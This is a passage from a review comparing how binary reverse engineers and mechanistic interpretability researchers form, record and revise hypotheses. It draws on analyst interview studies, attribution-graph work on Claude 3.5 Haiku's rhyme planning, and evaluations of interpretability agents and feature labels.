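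Types spread in a similar way. Suppose the data-logger analyst guesses that the eight unprotected bytes at the start of each record hold a time and a record number, four bytes each. The analyst defines a structure with these two fields and tells the decompiler that `record` points to one. The decompiler then replaces expressions such as `*(int *)(record + 4)` with `record->number` in every function that uses the structure. If the second field is really a length, all of those functions contain the same mistake, with no link to the evidence for the guess.

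Eight of the sixteen analysts in Votipka's study rebuilt data structures. Most also took notes, partly so they had less to remember. One analyst, P05V, said he can usually keep two operations on a variable in his head and writes down anything longer.

The annotations that appear in the most places have the least room for explanation. A function name appears at every call but holds only a few words. A comment can give a reason, but only people who visit that line will read it. Notes can contain the whole argument, but usually nothing in the program links to them.

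### Five analysts on their notes and dead ends

*Exploring Provenance Needs in Software Reverse Engineering* (Henry and Peterson, 2020) reports that experienced analysts have difficulty managing hypotheses, organising results and reporting findings. Provenance here means the record of how someone reached a conclusion, including unproductive steps. Henry's dissertation, *Analytic Provenance for Software Reverse Engineers* (2020), gives the details.

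Henry interviewed five analysts for about two hours each. He found them through contacts at national security organisations, and they had four to thirteen years' experience, with an average of 8.6. He encouraged them to give generic examples to avoid disclosing secrets, and security rules limited his use of recording devices in three of the interviews. The results therefore describe general habits rather than how a particular analyst handled a particular hypothesis.

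The analysts said they write down just enough to resume a task. They keep plain text files and small diagrams, and paste screenshots into programs such as PowerPoint or OneNote. These notes aren't linked to the code they describe. One analyst said he might record that he saw something interesting at a certain address and wants to follow it up. If he doesn't also write down what he suspected, he will have to work it out again when he returns.

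Analysts rarely record the paths that failed. A senior analyst estimated that eight out of ten hypotheses are dead ends, and said he had no process for telling colleagues not to look where he had already looked. "There are rarely remnants of dead ends," he said. His estimate is one person's impression, and the interviews by Votipka and colleagues include no count to compare it with.

Throwing these notes away makes sense for an individual, since nobody will read most of them, but it makes things harder for researchers and for colleagues who follow the same path. Someone studying a finished project file or a re-enactment would conclude that the analyst was hardly ever wrong, because both show the beliefs that survived.

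At the end of a job, the analysts typically write a report in Microsoft Word with a summary, screenshots and diagrams. One type, the "Software Quick Look", runs from 10 to about 50 pages. One analyst said he takes many screenshots to provide evidence. Screenshots of decompiled code are weaker evidence than they look, because they include names the analyst typed. A client who sees a function called steal_passwords in a screenshot is partly seeing the analyst's conclusion. Henry adds that a static image can't show how the analyst reached a finding, which makes the finding harder to check or build on.

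Notes don't transfer well between colleagues. One analyst said that probably only two or three things in another engineer's notes would make sense to him, and that he would still have to go through the code himself. *Investigating Collaboration in Software Reverse Engineering* (Wong, 2022) reports that reverse-engineering tools were not designed for collaboration. Two people with the same file must either work on separate copies and compare notes, or take turns on a shared one.

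These two arrangements should affect mistaken beliefs differently. An analyst who takes over a shared file inherits all the names in it, usually without the reasons for them. Analysts with separate copies repeat some of each other's work, but when they independently arrive at the same name, that is some evidence that the name is right. Wong interviewed experts with at least five years' experience and found that teams also use issue trackers, shared workspaces and version control, although fitting these into each person's way of working remains difficult. An issue tracker could hold the "don't look here" message that Henry's senior analyst missed, if someone took the time to write it.

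### Do analysts who annotate more understand more?

Two of the studies that logged analysts at work also counted their annotations:

| Average number of annotations | Experts | Novices |
|---|---|---|
| Mantovani and colleagues: comments | 24 | 11 |
| Mantovani and colleagues: renamed variables | 19 | 7 |
| Mantovani and colleagues: renamed functions | 12 | 2 |
| Basque and colleagues: all kinds, without a language model | 54 | 41 |
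| Basque and colleagues: all kinds, with a language model | 84 | 67 |

The experts in the RE-Mind study wrote more of all three kinds of annotation than the novices, but none of the differences is statistically significant (the p-values are 0.4 to 0.6). Since the averages are so far apart, this probably means a few people annotated heavily and many hardly at all. Mantovani and colleagues conclude that annotation has no significant relationship with performance. They had separated experts from novices by speed, so comparing the two groups is a fairly indirect test of whether annotating helps.

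They suspect that annotation matters more in larger programs and in teams. This seems right, since their programs were small and nobody else was going to read the names.

In the study by Basque and colleagues, experts and novices didn't differ significantly in how many names, types and comments they added by hand (p = 0.33). But people who added more by hand, whatever their experience, tended to earn higher understanding scores (p = 0.01). The researchers found no such correlation for annotations that the language model wrote directly into the program (p = 0.34).

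The pattern Basque and colleagues found is weak evidence that a name helps only if a person thought of it, because the same pattern would be expected if names were merely a by-product of understanding. An analyst usually names a function after working out what it does, so names typed by hand would correlate with understanding even if typing them did nothing for the analyst. A model's names appear whether or not the analyst has understood anything, so they would correlate with understanding only if they were useful or if better analysts asked for more of them. People who stay with a program longer also have more time both to annotate it and to understand it.

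The result for the model's annotations is also weaker than it looks, because it comes from only the 48 sessions in which participants had a model. Finding no correlation in those sessions doesn't show that none exists.

Some combinations of model and human actions were associated with better understanding. In the most common one, the participant renamed a function immediately after the model summarized it. This happened 154 times, after about a quarter of all summaries, and participants who did it more often had higher understanding rates (a correlation of 0.40). Understanding rates were also higher among participants who more often changed a function's type after a summary (0.32), and among those who more often renamed a function after the model had renamed its variables (0.42). The last combination occurred only 19 times in the study, so at least 29 of the 48 participants never used it.

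Basque and colleagues conclude that the model's most helpful answers were those that led to a human action. An equally plausible explanation is that people act on an answer when they already half understand the function, or when the function is easy. To find out whether renaming itself helps, researchers would have to prevent some analysts, chosen at random, from doing it. The eye-tracking experiments at Sandia did vary the names, but the researchers chose them, so the experiments can test whether reading a good name helps but not whether an analyst benefits from having to choose one.

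With a model, experts ended up with 56% more annotations in total and novices with 63% more, going by the averages in the table. The paper's introduction gives an increase of at least 66%. The researchers suspect that many of the extra annotations were noise. One novice complained that the model's documentation feature put big blocks of comments into the decompiled code and made it hard to read.

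The strong agents that Doria and colleagues tested didn't annotate at all. The top human analysts went back to reading code after 69% of their edits and made another edit after 21%, which suggests that they annotated as they went rather than in one session at the end.

Doria and colleagues suggest that people store what they learn in the project file, while agents may rely on their context. If so, analysts don't need annotations to understand a program as long as they can remember everything, which an agent could do with programs this small. The agent's context still contains the code behind its conclusion, but a colleague who later opens the project file finds no trace of the work except the final explanation.

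### Guessed names and tested names

Basque and colleagues' comparison of human and model names also gives an idea of how often names are wrong. They checked whether each new function name meant the same as the one in the source code. They were fairly lenient, and would accept handle_connection for a function called handle_request.

| Share of function names that matched | Humans | Language model |
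|---|---|---|
| 13 functions that implement known algorithms | 66% | 85% |
| 37 other functions | 65% | 57% |

The researchers call the first difference statistically significant, but they report a p-value of 0.4, far above their own threshold of 0.05. It may be a misprint for 0.04. Without a correction, the 85% is plausible but not firm evidence that models are good at recognising standard algorithms, which also fits the time experts saved on those functions. The second difference is not significant (p = 0.82).

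About a third of the names that people gave to functions didn't match what the functions do. Some of these names were probably vague rather than false, and analysts may have used others only as reminders. Still, anyone who took over one of these project files would have to assume that about a third of the function names were unreliable, and couldn't tell which ones from the names alone.

An analyst can record doubt in a name, as in maybe_check_record, or with a question mark in a comment. But this depends on personal habit, and colleagues may not share it or may remove the "maybe" because it's ugly. The participants in this study also wrote few comments. Experts averaged about two per program and novices about one, out of dozens of annotations, so most of their beliefs had no explanation attached. The RE-Mind participants commented more, perhaps because they were reading assembly, where people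 often need comments to keep track of what an instruction does.

Ghidra records whether a user typed each name, an automatic analysis produced it or it came from an imported file. This helps readers tell names chosen by a person from names generated by software, but it doesn't separate an analyst's guesses from their tested conclusions. The readability guideline that Votipka and colleagues drew from their interviews doesn't cover marking how sure the analyst is either.

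Henry built SensorRE, a tool that keeps the history of an analyst's beliefs. It works with the disassembler Binary Ninja and records every name change, type change, comment and highlight as a point in a diagram. Clicking on a point returns the disassembler to its state at that moment. When the analyst goes back and tries something else, the diagram branches.

For a renamed variable, the tool stores the old and new names and types, and the function's name and address. It would therefore show that someone had changed check_record to check_body_crc32, which a finished project file normally doesn't. The record has no field for the analyst's reason or confidence, although analysts can add remarks when they arrange the recorded steps into a presentation. A hypothesis that the analyst rejected without typing anything doesn't appear in the diagram, and many of the senior analyst's dead ends must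 be missing for this reason.

Henry and Peterson (2020) report in *SensorRE* that the tool was easy to use and improved participants' exploration. These findings don't show whether it helps people notice and correct mistaken names sooner, which is harder to test.

The harm done by wrong names is also hard to measure. The three participants who repeated the model's invented buffer overflow had received the claim as an answer to a question, so they could at least remember where it came from. Basque and colleagues list 18 findings, but none concerns what happened after someone misnamed a function. Their logs record renaming and later visits to other functions, so it should be possible to check whether people who misnamed a function then misunderstood the functions that call it.

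A language model could make an analyst's wrong guess last longer. When a participant asked for a summary, the software sent the model the function's decompiled text, which would normally include any names the participant had already assigned. Several experts valued this. One thought the suggestions improved after he had renamed a few things, and another got better results by naming the innermost functions first and then the functions that call them. Basque and colleagues found no correlation between such sequences and understanding. If an analyst wrongly guesses that a function encrypts data and names it accordingly, the model may well describe the calling function as sending encrypted data. The analyst could easily take this as independent support for the guess, although the description is based on the name they chose.

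Guides for volunteers who decompile old games advise people to leave something unnamed if they aren't sure what it does. Analysts know that a label like sub_401980 means nobody has named the function yet. But an analyst who is 80% sure then records nothing, and the next person has to start from scratch.

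## How interpretability researchers form and revise hypotheses

The analysts in the studies so far worked on programs that people had written. Developers of a neural network instead choose its overall design, and a training algorithm adjusts its parameters, often billions of numbers, until the network does well at a task such as predicting the next word of a text. The resulting network works, but its developers can't say how. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability treat the trained network as a program whose parts they have to find and explain. Like the analysts, they form hypotheses, test them and sometimes drop them, but there is much less evidence about how they do it, and most of it comes from what they have written about their own work.

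### Networks as compiled programs

Chris Olah, in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (2022), set out the comparison with compiled programs as a list of parallels:

| Compiled program | Neural network |
|---|---|
| The binary | The parameters |
| The processor or virtual machine that runs it | The network's architecture |
| The contents of memory | The activations, which are the numbers inside the network as it handles an input |
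| A variable | A neuron, or a direction in the activations |

Olah, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, thinks reverse engineering shows how people can understand a system that has far too many possible inputs to try. This is possible because the code is a finite description of what the program does with every input. P02V, whom Votipka and colleagues interviewed, relied on this when he ruled out a flaw without running the program. A neural network's parameters are also a finite description, though a very long one.

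To read that description, a researcher has to divide the activations into pieces that each mean something, much as a reverse engineer works out which bytes of memory form a variable. Olah calls this arguably the central task. It is usually easier with programs, because most bytes hold one thing, while many neurons respond to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore look for features, which are directions or learned units in the network's activity that they take to stand for something. Olah concedes that "feature" is surprisingly hard to define.

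The analogy with reverse engineering is weakest in how answers are checked. In the talk *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, Olah notes that training turns a goal directly into parameters, with nothing like source code in between. Basque and colleagues could compare analysts' function names with those in the source code, and the Decomperson contestants could compile their reconstructions and compare them with the target. Interpretability researchers have no original label to compare with the one they give a feature, so they can only check whether the network behaves as their explanation predicts.

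### Surveys and user studies

Nobody seems to have published a study that observes interpretability researchers at work or interviews them about particular hypotheses. Northeastern University has begun an interview study, but no results seem to have appeared. Its *Participant Information Sheet for Exempt Research* (2025) invites researchers to talk for 15 to 30 minutes about their projects and their difficulties with interpretability techniques. Interviews that short, without a shared screen, will probably reveal more about researchers' general habits and complaints than about how any one belief formed and changed.

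The closest thing to a survey is *Position* (2026), which covers the wider field of explainable AI. It reports answers from 43 researchers and practitioners to questions that included how they had checked whether their explanations were correct. Nine of them used only models simple enough to read directly, and some of these nine answered that the model was inherently interpretable, which doesn't show whether they had read it correctly. The 18 practitioners interviewed for *From Discovery to Adoption* (2023) worked with text data at a large technology company and used interpretability methods. Their difficulties began with formulating the problem.

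Other studies observed newcomers. In a workshop for *PatchLens* (2026), thirteen philosophy graduate students tried the logit lens, a technique that shows which word a network would predict if it stopped at an intermediate layer. Several said, unprompted, that they wanted a way to test whether the network uses what the logit lens shows. So newcomers can see the need for a causal test without much training. But several also said they trusted the technique because of the facilitators rather than its output. Users interviewed for *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (2026) also often relied on the facilitator for context.

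*ConceptViz* (2025) describes a tool tested with twelve computer science students and includes an example that comes close to an observed revision. A user found a feature that responded strongly to superhero names, then a second feature near it on the tool's map. Test inputs showed that the second feature responded to entertainment franchises such as Harry Potter but not to traditional heroes such as Hercules, so anyone who had assumed from its position that it represented heroes would have had to revise that hypothesis.

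### Nanda's four stages

The most detailed description of the process comes from advice by Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind and has supervised more than twenty papers. He divides a project into four stages. In ideation, the researcher chooses a problem. In exploration, they run many quick experiments and look at the data in different ways, with the sole aim of learning something. In understanding, they look for evidence for and against specific hypotheses. In distillation, they reduce the findings to a few claims and write them up, which often shows them that an experiment is missing.

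Nanda thinks junior researchers often get stuck because they believe they should be testing hypotheses when they are still exploring and have none worth testing. Once they have one, he suggests imagining that it is true, working out what else would follow, and looking for an experiment that separates it from other explanations. This test would have cast doubt on P11M's idea that a function only checked the internet connection, because that idea didn't explain the date conversion.

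Nanda's exploration stage corresponds roughly to overview and scanning in the model by Votipka and colleagues, and his understanding stage to focused experimentation. Their model has no stage like Nanda's ideation, probably because a client or employer usually supplies the reverse engineer's question. Nanda expects researchers to return to exploration when a hypothesis turns out to be badly posed or a result makes no sense. His account is one experienced supervisor's advice on how to do research, and nobody has measured how long researchers spend in each stage or how often they go back.

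Two other accounts suggest that wrong turns are common. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda says that most things researchers could try are not fruitful, so researchers need a way to fail fast. *LatentLens* (2026), a paper on how language models process images, ends with reflections by its first author, who resolves to test the simplest assumptions early in future and advises others to rerun experiments that someone has seemingly already done.

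Nanda has become pessimistic about fully reverse-engineering networks. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, his team proposes measuring progress on proxy tasks, which researchers can study now as stand-ins for the problem they care about. Like a penetration tester whose attack works, a researcher who does well on a proxy task may not need a hypothesis that fully explains the network.

### From a prompt to a diagram

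*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) describes ten investigations of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model that Anthropic released in October 2024. The model reads and writes tokens, which include words, parts of words and line breaks.

The team used the method from *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025). They first trained a replacement model, in which 30 million features take the place of neurons that are hard to interpret. Software then draws an attribution graph for a single prompt. Its nodes are the features active on that prompt, and its links are the influences of one feature on another. The software removes the nodes and links that contribute little. Because the replacement model doesn't match the original exactly, the graph also contains error nodes, which represent the difference and which nobody can interpret.

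To read the graph, the researchers look at passages of text that activate each feature and give the feature a short label, such as "Texas". They group features that have related meanings and play a similar role, and draw a simpler diagram of the groups. This diagram is only a hypothesis about the original model. They test it by suppressing one group of features or activating another in the original model and checking whether the output changes as the diagram predicts.

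For example, the model completed "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", and the diagram included a path from Dallas to Texas to Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". They had labeled and grouped the features before measuring the effect of any intervention, so they couldn't adjust a label to suit the result.

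### A couplet the team expected the model to improvise

In another investigation, the researchers asked the model for a rhyming couplet and supplied the first line, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model's most likely second line was "His hunger was like a starving rabbit", and the researchers wanted to know how it arrived at "rabbit".

The model writes one token at a time, and the researchers guessed that it would compose the line without much forethought and find a rhyme when it reached the end. If so, the graph should have shown two paths meeting at the last word, one for sense and one for rhyme. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, reports that the team "had set out to show that the model didn't plan ahead".

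They computed the graph backwards from "rabbit" and found an important group of features on the line break, before the second line began. Features active on the last word of the first line activated features for rhyming with its sound. The rhyming features activated features for the candidate words "rabbit" and "habit", which strengthened the features that make the model write "rabbit" at the end of the line. If the model chose its rhyme only at the end of the line, it would not need to represent "rabbit" at the line break.

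The new hypothesis was that the model plans, in the sense that it represents possible last words in advance and uses them to compose the line. The team tested it in several ways:

| Intervention | Result |
|---|---|
| Suppress "rabbit" at the line break | The line ends in "habit" |
| Add "green" at the line break | A sensible line that ends in "green" and no longer rhymes |
| Suppress "rabbit" and "habit" and add "green", at one token after another | The final word changes only when the intervention is at the line break |
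| Suppress "rabbit" and look at the middle of the line | The wording changes to suit "habit" |
| Add "rabbit" or "green" in 25 other poems | The line ends in the added word in 70% of cases |

The fourth test used a second graph. The model might have had possible rhymes ready without their affecting the rest of the line, so the researchers traced what led to the word "like" in the middle of the line. They found that the "rabbit" features also promoted features for comparisons such as "like a". Suppressing "rabbit" then changed the wording, as expected if the model writes towards a word it has already chosen.

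The researchers dropped the improvisation hypothesis after reading one graph, before any intervention, but they confirmed the planning hypothesis only by intervening. Participant C in Bryant's study did much the same with Angler.

### How well the tests support planning

The 70% probably means 35 of 50 lines, with two words tried in each of 25 poems, since 70% of 25 isn't a whole number. One of the published successes for "rabbit" ends in "hare", so the team may have counted close substitutes.

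Adding a word shows that the activity at the line break can control how the line ends. Suppressing "rabbit" is better evidence that it normally does, because this removes activity the model had produced by itself. But Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they investigated. They suggest that the replacement model may lack features for some of the words, or that the model may not always plan. If the model doesn't always plan, the original hypothesis is still true of some poems. The revised hypothesis should therefore be that the model often plans its rhymes. Anthropic's summary for general readers leaves out "often" and so claims a little too much.

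The finding is more credible because the researchers didn't expect planning and weren't looking for it when they read the graph. They did have an incentive to find it, though, because planning makes a more striking paper than improvisation. *What's the plan?* (2026), which compares implicit planning in several language models, found planning circuits similar to those in Haiku, so the finding is less likely to come from a quirk of one model.

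Some interventions are not real tests. The team's technique fixes the activity in the layers before a chosen point, so any effects on features in those layers must agree with the graph. Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that such agreement can be trivial, and they give most weight to what the model writes, which all the couplet tests measured.

The published cases are also the ones that worked. Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. This figure isn't comparable with the senior analyst's estimate in Henry's study that eight out of ten hypotheses are dead ends, because a failed prompt usually leaves the researchers with a graph they can't interpret, not a refuted hypothesis. Like most analysts' project files, the paper preserves very little of the work that led nowhere.

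### The couplet and the three phases

The team's work can be set beside the phases that Votipka and colleagues drew from their interviews:

| Phase | Analyst with a binary | Team with the couplet |
|---|---|---|
| Overview | Lists strings and calls, and sometimes runs the program | Chooses a behaviour and a prompt, and has software compute and prune a graph |
| Scanning | Follows cross-references and skims functions for beacons | Reads the texts that activate each feature, names and groups the features, and follows the links |
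| Focused experimentation | Runs the program under chosen conditions | Suppresses or adds features and compares the output with the diagram |

Researchers also loop back, as analysts do, and the second graph, for "like", is an example. The biggest difference in order is that researchers run the model first. Most reverse engineers begin by reading and run the program later to answer specific questions, but the team had nothing to read until the model had processed a prompt. In a review from August 2025, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues compare these graphs to "execution traces", because each one covers a single prompt. A graph can show how the model computes 57 + 39, but it doesn't directly show how the model adds numbers in general. For a question like P02V's, about every possible path, a graph is as limited as a debugger.

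Software also does more of the early filtering in the interpretability work. P16M decided for himself to ignore functions with a hundred cross-references. The interpretability software discards most of the graph before a person sees it, so a researcher can miss an important feature without ever having seen it.

The interpretability team also named things earlier than P01M, who called a function "read file" after working out what it did. The team labelled features from the texts that activate them, often before knowing what each feature contributed to the answer. Such a label describes when a feature is active, which may differ from what the feature does. A wrong label can mislead a researcher much as a wrong function name can.

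The two kinds of work look most alike in their experiments. Bryant made a program jump over the call he suspected of displaying the splash screen, and the team removed "rabbit" to see whether the line would end differently. However, interpretability researchers also have to decide how strongly to suppress or activate a feature, whereas an instruction either runs or doesn't. To make the model give a synonym of "small" instead of its opposite, Lindsey and colleagues had to activate the synonym features at six times their normal level, which they call an unnatural strength. An intervention that strong may show more about what the model can be made to do than about what it ordinarily does.

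Researchers can also vary the prompt, much as P03V prepared special input files. In an example by Isaac Kauvar in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), Haiku replied that it didn't know the square root of 27 when told to act as a preschool student, but answered correctly when told to act as a graduate student. One feature in the graph seemed to represent hard problems. It was also active for the graduate student, so it can't cause the refusal by itself. It wasn't active for the square root of 25, which Haiku answered as a preschooler, but when Kauvar activated it there, a refusal became more likely. The best explanation so far is that the refusal depends on both the persona and the difficulty. Kauvar reached it with one graph and a few comparisons, and presents it as a simple case study.

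Unlike an analyst with a binary, a researcher can ask a language model how it did something, but the answer can be wrong. When asked how it had added 36 and 59, Haiku described the method taught in school, adding the ones and carrying the 1. The graph instead showed one path that estimated the sum and another that worked out its last digit.

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that a trained reader can spot the key mechanisms in a graph in under ten minutes and understand the overall picture in one to two hours, though follow-up tests can take longer. These figures are for graphs that worked, on prompts of only tens of words.

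### When the tool may be responsible

P04V has learned what kinds of mistakes his decompiler makes, but interpretability researchers are still learning this about their tools. For example, some researchers found evidence that language models represent numbers as a helix and add them with trigonometry, while attribution graphs of addition show features that work like entries in an addition table. In their review, Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the replacement models used to build these graphs can break up geometric structures like the helix, so the table may partly be a product of the method.

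They are similarly undecided about rhyme. To find a word that rhymes with "bent", models seem to combine features for words that end in "-nt", "-en" and "-es" with features for the rhyme itself. The model may actually work this way, or the replacement model may have split one feature into several. Researchers at Goodfire, an interpretability company, applied the method to GPT-2, an older language model, with the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", which the model has to continue with a number above 11. They found features for particular ranges of years, and also one that promotes even numbers after odd ones, which does not help with this task. Their account differs somewhat from an earlier published account of the same behaviour, and the review attributes part of the difference to the way the replacement model learns its features.

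### Agents with a written procedure

Some researchers now have AI agents do this work, and the agents' instructions describe how their designers think an investigation should go. The agent in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) explains individual parts of a circuit, which is a group of connected components that together perform a task. It runs on Claude Opus 4.1, and its designers modelled it on a human researcher. In each round, the agent analyses the latest results, lists three to five hypotheses that could explain them, and proposes the next experiments with reasons for each.

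That is more hypotheses at once than Brooks or Klein would expect a person to consider. Nobody has watched interpretability researchers at work, so we can't tell whether they consider several explanations at a time or whether the designers were describing an ideal.

The instructions in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) also cover revision. A hypothesis has to specify what a component computes, which tokens it works on and what it contributes to later steps. If tests have refuted earlier hypotheses, the agent must explain why they failed and narrow the new one. An agent that follows these instructions leaves a written record of each hypothesis it gave up and why. Henry's senior analyst had no process for passing on his dead ends, and published papers on human investigations seldom list dead ends.

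## Which findings carry over to interpretability work

The studies of binary analysts suggest several habits that interpretability researchers could adopt. No published study seems to have tested any of these habits on them, so the advice here is inference. Some of it is much better supported than the rest, partly because certain habits depend on properties that programs have and neural networks lack.

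### What a program has that a network lacks

Reverse engineers can take some shortcuts fairly safely because a great many programs share the same compilers and libraries, and therefore the same conventions. P02V, one of the analysts Votipka and colleagues interviewed, said of a function's first instructions that he could "safely skip those" because he knew the compiler had put them there to save some values. He then found the function's arguments in the registers he expected. Two of the sixteen analysts used tools such as a server that recognises and names well-known functions. Training imposes no such conventions on a network, so a pattern that means one thing on one kind of text may mean something else on another.

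Programs also have source code, so researchers can check analysts' answers against it, as Basque and colleagues did with function names. Interpretability researchers sometimes check against published explanations instead, which are much less useful than source code when they contain mistakes. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* compares AI systems' explanations of six circuits with those from earlier human studies, and attributes some of the disagreements to incomplete or subjective human explanations.

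Programmers divide a program into functions, and much of that division survives compilation, so analysts can study one function at a time. In a neural network, researchers must also decide what counts as a part. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) describes a tiny network, with two hidden layers of three units, that computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. A network could compute this as "A or B, but not both" or as "A without B, or B without A". The two methods give the same output for every input but have different intermediate steps. The paper reports that incompatible explanations of the same network passed the strict causal tests used in interpretability, and that each algorithm fitted in several places in the network.

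XOR has only four possible inputs, which limits what any test can distinguish, and tests on larger networks may well rule out more explanations. But the result shows that an explanation can pass an intervention test without being the only one that fits.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that networks contain implicit explanations that researchers can extract. They add that the field can succeed only if a conjecture they call the Principle of Explanatory Optimism holds. Analysts of ordinary software don't need such a conjecture, because they know somebody wrote the program in parts and for a purpose.

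Neural networks are often easier to experiment on than software. A researcher who has the parameters can read and change any internal value, then rerun the same prompt. Debuggers allow something similar, but malware may detect them, and some software is hard to get running. Habits that rely on testing should therefore transfer better than those that rely on recognition.

### Decide early what to ignore

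There is good evidence that experienced analysts skip a lot of code. In the RE-Mind study, experts left more of the code unopened than novices. Basque and colleagues report that novices went back 240% more often to a long file-listing function that nobody needed for the answer, and say experts avoided it because of their skill. The evidence that skipping is what makes experts good is weak, since the RE-Mind experts saved most of their time by understanding the relevant code sooner.

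An interpretability researcher could start from one behaviour and leave out whatever doesn't affect it, as the software that prunes attribution graphs already does. It seems safer to skip a feature because its measured influence on the output is small than because of its label, since many labels are wrong.

Even a measured influence can mislead researchers. If several parts of a network each support a complete explanation, as in the XOR example, finding one doesn't justify ignoring the others. Examining a random sample of the discarded parts would be an easy safeguard. Binary analysts don't seem to do this, but they have less need to, because a function that the program never calls can't affect what it does.

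### Treat a suggestive sign as a reason to test

Most analysts in the interview study ran the program to test their hypotheses, and some who relied on a clue without testing it made mistakes. P11M, for example, saw three web addresses and concluded that a function checked the internet connection, but missed that it also returned the time. Nobody has compared analysts who test their guesses with analysts who don't, so the evidence that testing helps binary analysts consists of examples. The evidence for testing is much stronger in interpretability, where researchers have measured how often suggestive clues mislead.

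Researchers usually infer what a neuron or feature means from the texts that activate it most. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) shows how misleading these texts can be. The sentences that most activated neuron 221 of BERT, a language model, differed between collections of text. In a collection of Quora questions, they were about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia, they were statements that began with a date. In novels, they all described someone taking an object out of something, such as a walkie-talkie out of a coat. Anyone who had used only one collection would have formed a clear but wrong idea of the neuron.

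The researchers found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across four collections. They also tried random directions, which are arbitrary mixtures of the neurons' activity that there is no reason to think the model uses. Two people looked for a pattern in each set of ten top sentences:

| Source of the ten sentences | Sets examined | Both people found a pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Most activating for a neuron | 25 | 80% |
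| Most activating for a random direction | 33 | 82% |
| Chosen at random | 29 | 14% |

A clear pattern was therefore not evidence that a neuron meant anything. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this mainly to how BERT arranges sentences. Similar sentences lie close together, so the most extreme ones in any direction tend to resemble each other. Each collection of sentences also occupies its own region. Their study mainly covered the last layer of one model.

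Researchers have since turned from neurons to features found by a sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to represent a model's activity as a combination of a few units from a large set. A language model usually writes the labels for these features after reading the texts that activate each one most. In *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, Karne (2026) tested such labels for Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. The labels came from Neuronpedia, a public website where researchers look up features.

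Karne used 300 sentences in English, Russian and Serbian. People write Serbian in both the Latin and the Cyrillic alphabet, and software can convert one to the other without loss, so the same Serbian sentence exists in two forms that differ only in their letters. Karne selected features that were active on both an English sentence and a Russian paraphrase of it, and that had a label describing content. The table shows how often these features were inactive on other versions of the same sentence, in the earliest and latest of the four layers tested:

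| Version of the sentence | Layer 16 | Layer 53 |
|---|---|---|
| English paraphrase | 14.8% | 7.3% |
| Russian original | 16.6% | 15.4% |
| Serbian, Latin alphabet | 20.8% | 25.6% |
| Serbian, Cyrillic alphabet | 21.3% | 34.6% |

One feature labelled "political leaders" was inactive on the Cyrillic version of a sentence about a leader, Hu, advising developing countries. The gap between English and Serbian is partly due to how Karne chose the features, which were ones that responded to the English and Russian sentences. The difference between the two Serbian alphabets doesn't have this problem. Karne also looked only at the last token of each sentence, so a feature that responded only earlier in the sentence would count as a miss.

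In a manual check, the labels of the missed features mostly fit the texts they came from, so a researcher who reread those texts to verify a label would have found nothing wrong. The test has to use different texts, including some where the feature should be inactive.

Different tests also support different claims about a feature. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, separates three claims about a sentiment feature: that it predicts whether a text is positive, that adding it makes the model write more positively, and that the model uses it when judging sentiment. Evidence for one claim doesn't establish the others. Suppressing "rabbit" in the rhyme case tested the third kind of claim, whereas the top texts used to label a feature are evidence only for the first.

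This habit probably transfers best of all, and interpretability researchers need it more than binary analysts do. Participant P04V could reasonably stop at two independent signs that an array was a deck of cards, but the texts that activate a feature most strongly aren't independent evidence when they all come from a single collection. The main obstacle is the number of features, so researchers can carefully test only those on which a conclusion depends.

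### Make the step from reading to intervention cheap

Most analysts in the interview study had to copy information by hand between their reading tools and their debuggers, and some avoided switching. One analyst, P04V, wanted to pick a place in the disassembler, run the program and see there which instructions had handled the user's data. Votipka and colleagues recommend tools that pass information in both directions, but they knew of no complex analysis that did so and say their guidelines still need validation. People plausibly test more when testing is easy, but nobody has shown that this leads them to better conclusions.

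The best interpretability evidence comes from AI systems. The agent in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* could write its own prompts, replace a component's output with its value on another prompt, and immediately see how the model's answer changed. It averaged about 14 tool calls and four or five rounds of experiments per component. A simpler system had to explain each component in one pass from a fixed batch of results. Its explanations agreed with the published human ones about as well as the agent's did.

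This is only weak evidence against quick interventions. Both systems used Claude Opus 4.1, which could list the parts of the best-known of these circuits and their functions from memory. The scoring also didn't count ruling out alternatives. For example, the agent proposed changing a sentence about giving into one about talking to see whether a component was specific to giving, a test that a system that reads only a fixed batch can't run.

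Interventions on a model are easy to run, and researchers can vary where they intervene, how strongly and on which prompt, so someone who tries twenty combinations will probably find one that fits the hypothesis. Binary analysts seldom have this problem, because making a program jump over a call involves far fewer choices. Interpretability researchers would therefore do well to write down the intervention and the predicted result before they run it, and to report how many they tried.

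### Show results beside the part they concern

All sixteen analysts preferred tools that tie results to particular lines of code. Lighthouse, for example, is a disassembler add-on that highlights the blocks of code that ran and can show which blocks one run reached and another didn't. P03V used a separate program to solve sets of conditions, but only because she knew of no tool that would show the answers in the binary. The preference was strong, but the interviews don't show that analysts make fewer mistakes with such tools.

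For interpretability, the habit would mean showing a feature's label together with the texts that contradict it and the results of any interventions on it. A study for *Explanation Navigator* (2026) suggests that showing evidence side by side isn't enough. Its participants, who weren't interpretability researchers, used a dashboard that explained a model's predictions in several ways. One participant ranked the model's inputs from a chart that can't support a ranking, since it shows only how predictions change as one input varies. The participant then took a second chart that seemed to agree as confirmation.

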